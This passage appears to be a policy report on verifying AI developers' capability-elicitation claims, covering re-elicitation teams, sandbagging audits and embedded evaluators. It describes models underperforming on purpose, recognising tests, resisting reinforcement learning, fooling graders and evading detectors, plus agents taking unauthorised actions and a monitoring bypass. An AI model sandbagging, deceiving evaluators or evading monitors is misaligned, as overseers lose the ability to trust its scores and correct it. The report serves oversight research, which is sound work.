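In the bottom row, the search looks almost complete, but team B may have just repeated team A's work. Even the middle row could be badly wrong. If the model could do 40 tasks, but 20 of them need a kind of fine-tuning that neither team tried, the formula will give about 20 however carefully the teams search. The estimate is also too low when tasks differ in difficulty, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

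XBOW's figures show the same problem in practice. In a single run, its agent with GPT-5 found 70% of the security flaws that its previous setup had found. A capture-recapture estimate would be that the GPT-5 agent finds about 70% of all the flaws in those targets, but this is probably too high, because both agents ran in XBOW's system and would both miss any flaw that the system cannot detect.

The estimate can also be too high. If team A concentrates on breaking codes and team B on attacking websites, they will have few tasks in common even if together they have found nearly everything. The organiser should therefore choose teams with different methods but ask each to attempt every task.

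A third team using a different approach can test the estimate. If the estimate is that 20 tasks can be unlocked, and the first two teams have unlocked 16 of them, then only one or two of eight tasks unlocked by the third team should be new. If five are new, the estimate was far too low. An organiser with only two teams should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### What a gain or a failure proves

If outsiders elicit much more capability than the developer did, their result refutes the developer's claim that its elicitation was adequate, provided they used no more resources than the claim assumes an attacker has. For example, a team that spent $5 million on fine-tuning has not refuted a claim about criminals who have only the public interface.

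Outsiders may show that the developer's elicitation was inadequate without disproving its rule-out claim. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the developer reported 20% and outsiders get 45%. The developer clearly missed a great deal, but the model is still below the threshold. The safety margin has shrunk from 40 points to 15, and the outsiders who found the first 25 points may well find more. The regulator should treat the rule-out claim as suspended until the developer has tested again with the better method.

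If the outsiders elicit no more than the developer did, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to expose a weak effort. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer's elicitation was weak, and that outsiders never get a large gain over a strong effort. If the team would expose a weak effort 90% of the time, finding no gain lowers the regulator's estimate from 30% to 4%. If the team would expose one only half the time, the estimate falls to 18%. If the team would expose one only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 28%, and the regulator has learned almost nothing.

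An outside team's chance of eliciting more than the developer did depends on its skill, access and budget, and a serious lack of any one can make that chance close to zero. Experts in hacking agents who have only a public interface and a week may do no better than novices with full access. Gringras and Salahshoor note that on some agent tasks METR found much larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions. A weak outside team can therefore easily miss a capability, even in a very strong model.

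The regulator could test a team's skill before the exercise by giving it an older model with a low score that a known but unpublished method can double. If the team cannot find that improvement, its failure to raise the new model's score is weak evidence that the score cannot be raised. The test would be most informative if it used the same kind of task and the same time limit as the real exercise.

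### Cost, security and creating the capability

The prize money in Palisade's contests was a small part of the total cost. The team behind CAI spent about 500 hours developing its agent. At $100 an hour, that time would be worth $50,000, nearly seven times the prize pool. Another entrant spent 17 hours and also solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first competition, so long preparation seems to matter mainly on harder tasks.

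For tasks of moderate length, labour costs more than computing. Ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks would cost $10,000 at AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, while two engineers working for eight weeks at $100 an hour would cost $64,000. Computing becomes the larger expense when the tasks would take a person weeks. An attempt that used a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200 at the rate of AISI's most expensive attempts, so 1,000 of them would cost up to $1.2 million, which a large developer could easily afford but most nonprofits could not.

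Deep access also creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, leak ways around the safety filters, or carry know-how from one company to another. They think temporary accounts, screened staff, on-site work and interfaces that don't expose the weights can probably control these risks. These measures slow the team down, so the organiser should allow extra time.

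The model may cause harm during the exercise. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). A re-elicitation team gives the model more time, more tools and instructions to keep trying, which could each make such an incident worse. The team should therefore use machines with no route to the internet and have staff ready to stop a run.

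The hardest problem is that a team that succeeds has created the dangerous capability it was testing for. If it fine-tunes a model to give better help with dangerous biology, the new weights are more dangerous than the ones it received. This is sometimes unavoidable. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. A tester can check whether the safeguard withstands fine-tuning in a particular model only by trying to restore what the developer removed.

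Wallace and colleagues faced this problem with gpt-oss. They described their method only in outline and did not release the retrained weights. Outside teams should do the same, and should use harmless stand-in tasks wherever these measure the same skill. They can do the fine-tuning on the developer's premises and should keep the resulting model in secure storage there until a second expert has checked the score. Deleting the weights after that is safer than keeping them, but it prevents anyone from rerunning the test.

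Trying to elicit more than the developer did is not worth the danger when the developer already treats its model as having passed the threshold. An open bounty is also unsuitable for dangerous biology, because it would pay strangers to get better at eliciting the help that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

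## Checking whether performance was held back on purpose

If an outside team cannot beat the developer's score, it may have reached the model's limit, or the developer or the model may be holding the score down on purpose. A developer that deliberately arranges a weak test leaves evidence in its records and in its staff's memories. If the model is underperforming on its own, everyone at the company may sincerely believe the score, so outsiders have to look for evidence in the model.

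A regulator deciding only whether to accept a rule-out claim doesn't need to know who held performance back, because a higher score counts against the claim whatever caused the first, lower one. It does need to know before fining the developer. California's law, for example, exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If the model was responsible, its low scores on other tests also become doubtful.

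### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. According to US regulators, the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The car ran its pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid for the work without suspecting fraud. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, though both passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads.

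Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated its software. California's regulator then tested an updated car in a laboratory, repeating one part of the official test cycle, and the emissions kept rising as the car ran. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares Volkswagen with an AI developer that hides its model's capabilities from auditors. The developer could train its model to fail whenever a prompt looks like a known biology test. As the nearest equivalent to a road test, an outsider can ask for the same skill in forms the developer did not prepare for, such as new questions, a different layout or another language. She can also use an account that the developer doesn't recognise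 as hers. The public version may refuse dangerous questions, so this works best with harmless questions that need the same skill.

The road test caught Volkswagen because its cars' excess emissions showed up on almost any long drive. A model's hidden capability may appear only under one unusual condition that nobody outside the company would think to try, so the developer's records matter more than Volkswagen's did. To train a model to fail, a developer needs a set of wrong answers, staff to prepare it and computing time. Evidence of that work may show up in the run register and compute logs, or an employee may disclose it.

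Uneven scores are another clue, for example if a model is excellent at general biology but poor on viruses. The developer may have an innocent explanation, because some companies remove dangerous material from the training data as a safeguard. A developer that did this should be able to show what it removed.

### Hiding a capability to see who can find it

Checking a detection method requires a model whose true capability is known, so researchers train a model to hide a capability they can measure and see whether testers can recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. Each model learned to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated one with 1 billion parameters.

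The team then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Examples from a weak model recovered only part of the performance, however many the team used. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, because human experts may be unable to write good enough examples.

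### The UK institute's auditing game

The 2024 experiments measured recovery in models that the researchers knew were locked, but in a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise at AISI. One group built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second group of testers had to work out which ones. The builders gave some models strange but harmless habits to mislead the testers.

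For the first 160 person-hours, the testers could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They could also fine-tune the models during the next 80.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without fine-tuning | Verdict with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks by imitating a weaker model | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | Right | Wrong |
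| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | Wrong | Wrong |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | Wrong | Right |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small public model, padded to look larger | Wrong | Wrong |

After the first stage, the testers were confident that only Cedar was fit for release. Its transcripts contained nothing suspicious because it made the same mistakes a weaker model would make. The testers suspected Yew because they had expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was a copy of the small model they were using as their trusted reference.

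The testers exposed Cedar's sandbagging by fine-tuning it on one correct transcript for each task, which raised its scores sharply. They ran out of time to do the same with Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the gain from fine-tuning did not come from removing sandbagging. A tester therefore can't tell from the size of a gain how much performance was held back.

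Harmless models improved too. One correct example raised the score of one of them, Baobab, by 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the testers still believed it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train on the test task as a precaution. This advice suits someone checking a rule-out claim, who needs the model's best score more than an explanation of its first score.

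Several other methods failed or gave unclear results.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Raised some harmless models' scores more than Cedar's |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gain on either sandbagging model |
| Training on a different task | Helped with Cedar, but not with Oak |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Picked out Cedar, but also reacted to double negatives |
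| Adding random noise to the weights | Best scores averaged 9% above normal on tasks where the model sandbagged and 4% above on other tasks |

The trigger for underperformance can be narrow. Oak underperformed when the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation, and regained its full capability when the indentation was two spaces. A tester who happened to make that change would have removed the underperformance without any training.

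The game used one team of testers and too few models to provide reliable error rates. It also represents a dishonest developer better than a model that sandbags by itself, because the builders trained the underperformance in directly. A model that has to work out when to hold back might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and resist the testers' methods. Concealment probably accounts for much of the difficulty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that flagged neither of two harmless models and caught all three that had been trained to sabotage the company but not to hide what they were doing.

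### When training fails to recover the capability

If testers have no good examples but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A common version compares each attempt with others at the same task. Its central quantity is

A_i = R_i − R̄

where R_i is the score of attempt i and R̄ is the average for the group. Attempts with a positive A_i become more likely in future. If every attempt scores zero, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Suppose a model lets itself succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, and the training makes 16 attempts at each task. A group would then contain a success only about 0.16% of the time.

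In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit this weakness. For biology, they simulated the method that Wallace and colleagues had used on gpt-oss. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biology and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on related ones. Fine-tuning on example transcripts quickly recovered the hidden capability. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could also detect them, so simple versions of this strategy are not hard to catch.

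Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually worked on their locked models, but those models only imitated a weaker model, while Jang's followed a deliberate strategy. If a developer reports that reinforcement learning did not raise a score, a reviewer should ask whether the developer first fine-tuned the model on good examples.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 experiment, deals with models that are more capable than their supervisors. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. They then tried to recover its capability with help only from much weaker models.

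Fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning could reliably stop the model from sandbagging. According to MATS, a research programme that took part, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to fool the grader. Fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Even the combination worked only if the model could not tell training from ordinary use. Otherwise the model could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Testers should therefore use the same prompts, tools and format in training as in the final test.

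### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look safe in tests and behave differently after release. Such a model could also hide a dangerous skill during tests.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. In one pre-release test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). These rates come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

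A model that suspects it is being tested may still do its best. The law firm CMS, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), summarises a December 2025 AISI report that found models could sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Since then, Jang and colleagues have found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back in training if they know enough about how the training works. Hobbhahn also reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it.

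Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from models' written reasoning, as the policy institute IAPS notes in *Evaluation Awareness*. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, so a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### What an outsider can check

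An outsider who can only send prompts and read answers can use a check that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing produces 12 or fewer right answers only about once in 1,000 times, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour one answer position instead of avoiding the right answer. Cedar would probably pass this check too, because the weaker model it imitated was not avoiding right answers either. A very low score is therefore good evidence of sandbagging, but an ordinary score is only weak evidence against it.

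| Access | Main checks | What finding nothing supports |
|---|---|---|
| Records and staff | Compare the run register with the compute logs, look for training on wrong answers, question the testers | The developer probably did not arrange a weak test, if the records are complete |
| Prompts and outputs | Rewrite the questions, change the format, look for scores below chance | The model probably has no crude or easily triggered form of sandbagging |
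| Fine-tuning | Train on good examples of the same task, then use reinforcement learning | The model probably has no hidden skill at that task that this training could release |
| The model's internals | Use probes, add noise to the weights | Slightly more than fine-tuning alone |

Permission to fine-tune the model is the most valuable on this list. Many methods that alter a model's internal activity need its weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can already recover hidden capabilities by fine-tuning. Detectors are also fragile. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector that catches a sandbagging model can miss a version retrained to evade it.

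Testers can rehearse on a model that is known to sandbag, just as a re-elicitation team can first prove its skill on an older model. AISI has published its sandbagging models for practice. It would be better still for a third party to password-lock a copy of the model under test and give it to the team without the password. A successful rehearsal is encouraging but not conclusive, because Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

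If a team passes the rehearsal, fine-tunes the released model on good examples of the test task, and still barely raises its score, an outsider can reasonably conclude that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging on that task in any of the ways researchers have studied. This doesn't rule out sandbagging altogether, since a developer could in theory hide behaviour that no practical test would find. The conclusion also doesn't extend to other tasks. Oak sandbagged only on hacking puzzles, and training it on other tasks didn't reveal that.

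## Placing evaluators inside the company

A remote tester can fine-tune a model and ask for test records, but only those she knows about. An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator who works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. She can open internal systems, read documents and talk to staff, so she may find evidence that the company wouldn't have thought to send.

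A run register may list the runs that testers abandoned, but an evaluator inside the company can ask the testers why they gave up. She can also see which scaffolds the company's engineers use for their own work. If one of them is stronger than the scaffold used in the reported tests, the reported score is probably too low, and a remote tester would not know that the better scaffold existed. She can talk to any employee who argued for another month of fine-tuning and was overruled. She can also check calendars and code history to see whether "eight weeks of elicitation" meant eight weeks of work or a few days spread over two months.

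Old training records can also help evaluators check elicitation. Apollo Research proposes, mainly as a way to detect scheming, that outsiders examine a model's whole post-training, including saved intermediate versions, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. If a model's hacking scores fell suddenly between two saved versions, the evaluator could ask whether someone had trained it to fail.

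A developer could send much of this material to a remote tester. In a proposal for embedded assessments from the policy institute GovAI, Charnock and colleagues accept that remote evaluators can also request documents and interview staff. But they expect on-site evaluators to get answers faster and to notice when a document doesn't match what they observe. With evaluators on site, sensitive material can also stay on the company's devices, which reduces the risk of theft.

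### The record so far

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, changing one software setting made Anthropic's system misclassify its agents' traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Faults in a company's test software could be just as hard to spot from outside.

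In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so many records to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Company heads then made larger promises. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

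On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). The table includes the two earlier assessments.

| Assessment | Subject | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, one person for three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Some of the monitoring systems only |
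| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, six days | The Hugging Face incident | No queries to the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | Pre-approved staff, and a scope now in dispute |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
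| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these covers the elicitation of dangerous capabilities, though two come close. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR may run its own "elicitation experiments", but these are meant to draw out misbehaviour, not to find the most a model can do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task). OpenAI could extend this kind of review to tests of hacking or biology without inventing a new process, because someone checking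 elicitation would ask a similar question about those tests.

OpenAI's programme also offers less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks the tests were weak may not want the company to know about that conversation.

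OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. An agreement that listed the models, training stages and records by name would make this kind of dispute less likely.

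### GovAI's design

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. They chose these areas because they are central to the risks of a company's own use of AI, seem practical to assess soon, and are hard to examine without an employee's access. They want later assessments to cover more areas, such as the protection of model weights.

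Elicitation would be a sensible fourth area, because METR based its October judgement that Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly on their limited capabilities.

GovAI's proposal sets out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make. The last column applies its recommendations to elicitation.

| Choice | GovAI's recommendation | In a check on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring, security controls and alignment, at a minimum | Add tests of dangerous capabilities |
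| Information | The same access as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Run registers, internal scaffolds and private interviews with testers |
| Duration | Continuous | From the first test plan until the company withdraws the model |
| Timing | Extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes | A new check when staff build a much better scaffold |
| Terms | Agreed in advance, including independence and legal protection | A guaranteed compute budget for the evaluator's own attempts |
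| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | A report in time for the decision to release the model |
| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | The board hears of any score above the threshold |

Developers may hesitate to let evaluators in because an evaluator could overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor. Bank supervision raises the same problem, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Lawyers may also worry about what the evaluator writes down, since a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues think careful terms can manage most of these risks, but say developers will largely have to accept the chance of embarrassment because evaluators are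 there to find faults.

They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This would be a bad idea for elicitation, because a company could invite several evaluators, withdraw from the assessments that went badly and publicise the one that went well. If a contract has such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the developer used it.

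### Testing the claim piece by piece

An evaluator with wide access could spend months reading interesting documents without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that she organise her work around the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) does this for scheming. It lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence: training did not reward subversion, strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it inside the company, and staff would detect any reasoning about it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines the same four claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies the method to monitoring with six claims, including that monitors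 cover every internal use of the models and would detect a rogue agent.

The method also suits elicitation. Take the hypothetical claim that criminals with 10 attempts at each of 20 simulated networks have less than a 10% chance of breaking into any given network. The developer's evidence is 5,700 failed attempts. That evidence is only as good as four smaller claims about how the testers worked.

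| Smaller claim | What the evaluator examines | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The register lists every setup that staff tried on these networks | Compute logs, code history and interviews | An unlisted run that broke in |
| No tool inside the company gets more from the model than the reported scaffold | The scaffolds that coding and security teams use every day | A higher score with one of those scaffolds |
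| The testers stopped because more work brought no gain | Calendars, code history and messages from the last weeks of testing | Progress that was still rising when the release date arrived |
| The company answered its own staff's serious objections | Private interviews and comments on draft results | An objection that managers ignored |

Suppose the register matches the compute logs, so the first claim holds. An engineer then mentions that the company's security team uses a scaffold in which the model delegates work to copies of itself. The testers never tried it. The evaluator uses it for 10 attempts on each of the 20 networks, which would cost about $2,000 at AISI's average, and the model breaks into six of them.

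If the true chance were 10% on every network, about two would be compromised on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. The second claim is therefore false, and the rule-out claim probably is too. The developer could fairly object that its imagined criminals can run published tools but cannot write new ones. The evaluator would then have to find out whether such criminals could download a similar scaffold.

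Two break-ins would have mattered even though they would not have disproved the 10% limit. All 5,700 failures came from the weaker scaffold, so the developer would need to repeat the tests with the better one before relying on the results.

The terms of OpenAI's pilots would make this work harder. The evaluator might never meet the engineer if he was not on the approved list. Without access to Slack, she would lose some of the best evidence on the third and fourth claims. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The evaluator could run the scaffold to establish its strength, but she would need calendars or code history to support a tester's complaint that he had only three days. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is valuable because a refusal is some evidence.

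### Independence and future access

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators who control their own reports and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Under its conditions, companies should invite several organisations with different expertise, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms, and companies should be able to redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or customers' privacy.

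OpenAI's agreements meet some of these conditions. It chose four organisations, and Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce controls its report and can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. But it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn nothing from its assessment of a rule-out claim about such a model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would still see them.

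The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard with a checklist that evaluators complete about their independence, access and conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are early adopters. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses people who left recently or have a pending job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

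He gives examples of both. METR could answer "no" to the checklist's question even though one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, which METR disclosed elsewhere in its report. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist did not mention his former job. AEF-1 tells evaluators in general terms to disclose relevant conflicts, but an evaluator who is unsure what counts as relevant will probably rely on the specific questions. The Forum should therefore add a question about recent and prospective jobs.

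Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not explicitly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and none of these ties proves that anyone softened a finding. But a competitor's interest could push an evaluator to be too harsh, which would also make its report less reliable.

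Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators hope to be invited back. No disclosure form can remove that hope. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses much of its work. Transluce plans a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the details. Even without a threat from OpenAI, Transluce can see that a harsh first report might affect those negotiations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues more broadly that evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that embedding evaluators on those companies' terms could lead to capture by the industry.

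This is a strong objection to voluntary arrangements but a weaker one to embedding itself. A contract could guarantee access for several years and require the company to explain publicly if it ends that access early. A regulator could also choose the evaluators and compel the company to admit them, as the EU's AI Office can already do when it appoints experts to evaluate a model. When the law requires the company to grant access, evaluators have much less to lose by publishing unfavorable findings.

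### Whether companies act on the findings

In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. Of 211 findings about possible safety hazards, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one led to binding action.

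These figures probably understate how often companies act, because the study could count only what companies had published. A developer may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault. But outsiders cannot check whether an unannounced fix worked, so it gives the public little assurance even if it did.

If the company fixes a problem without announcing it, an embedded evaluator can check the fix by testing it on the live system. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. When the company repeats its tests with a better scaffold, it should publish the new score beside the old one and let the evaluator see the transcripts.

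## Giving an audit opinion on elicitation

After finishing her work, an evaluator has to tell other people how far they can rely on the developer's claim. Financial auditors do this every year and have agreed on a vocabulary for it. Their standards also cover how to check a figure when nobody can look up the true one, a problem very close to elicitation.

### What assurance means

A financial auditor aims for reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. The accounting profession's global body, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes reasonable assurance in its *International Standard on Auditing 200* as high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

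A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. In a rule-out claim, a shortfall in elicitation is material if correcting it could lift the score over the threshold. Small faults can add up, so financial auditors set a lower limit for each part of the accounts than for the whole. An elicitation auditor could do the same. If a model scored 45% against a threshold of 60%, she might investigate any fault that could have lowered the score by five points, because three such faults could account for the 15-point gap.

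The auditor needs evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Thousands of failed attempts with a broken tool would be plentiful but not appropriate evidence.

The evaluator must also work with professional scepticism, which IFAC defines as a questioning mind that is alert to signs of error or fraud. An evaluator who only reruns the developer's tests, and never looks for a method that might get better results, is not sceptical enough.

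Limited assurance requires less work and leaves more risk. According to the profession's *Glossary* (2009), the auditor states her conclusion in negative form. Ciferi, which publishes a guide to these engagements, gives the usual wording as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information is wrong. An auditor could truthfully write this after checking very little, so readers need to know what work she did.

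### The four kinds of opinion

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | An equivalent for elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | She has enough evidence and found no material misstatement | She tried strong alternative methods and none changed the result |
| Qualified | One part of the accounts has a material error or a gap in the evidence | The tests were sound on 19 simulated networks, but the twentieth never started properly |
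| Adverse | Material errors are so widespread that the accounts mislead | A well-known scaffold breaks into six of the 20 networks |
| Disclaimer | She lacks so much evidence that she cannot form an opinion | The developer withholds most of its transcripts |

Under IFAC's standard, an auditor who cannot get reasonable assurance, and for whom a qualified opinion would not be enough, must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. An elicitation auditor should publish a disclaimer, because readers cannot tell a quiet withdrawal from an audit that never began.

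This duty still applies when the auditor does less work, as in limited assurance. *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), has model limited assurance reports for companies' sustainability statements that include both an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer.

### Checking a figure that nobody can look up

A carmaker has to record the cost of future warranty repairs before it knows how many cars will break down. Companies also estimate what a pending lawsuit will cost or how many customers will fail to repay loans. The international rules for auditing these estimates are in ISA 540, which AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* reproduces in full. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of listed companies, and its *AS 2501* covers the same subject.

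A capability score is also an estimate, because nobody can look up a model's maximum capability. Both standards give the auditor three ways to check an estimate, which she can use alone or together.

| Approach | For warranty costs | For elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test how the company made the estimate | Check its repair records and the breakdown rate it assumed | Methodology review |
| Make an independent estimate | Calculate the cost from other data | Re-elicitation |
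| Look at later events | See how many cars came back in the following months | Capabilities that people discover after release |

When the auditor tests the company's process, she examines its methods, data and main assumptions. The PCAOB tells her to concentrate on assumptions that the company could manipulate, or that would greatly change the estimate if they changed slightly. Token caps and scaffolds fit both descriptions. If the company found that different methods gave very different estimates, she must find out why it chose the method it did. For example, a developer that tried three scaffolds and reported the weakest result would have to explain that choice.

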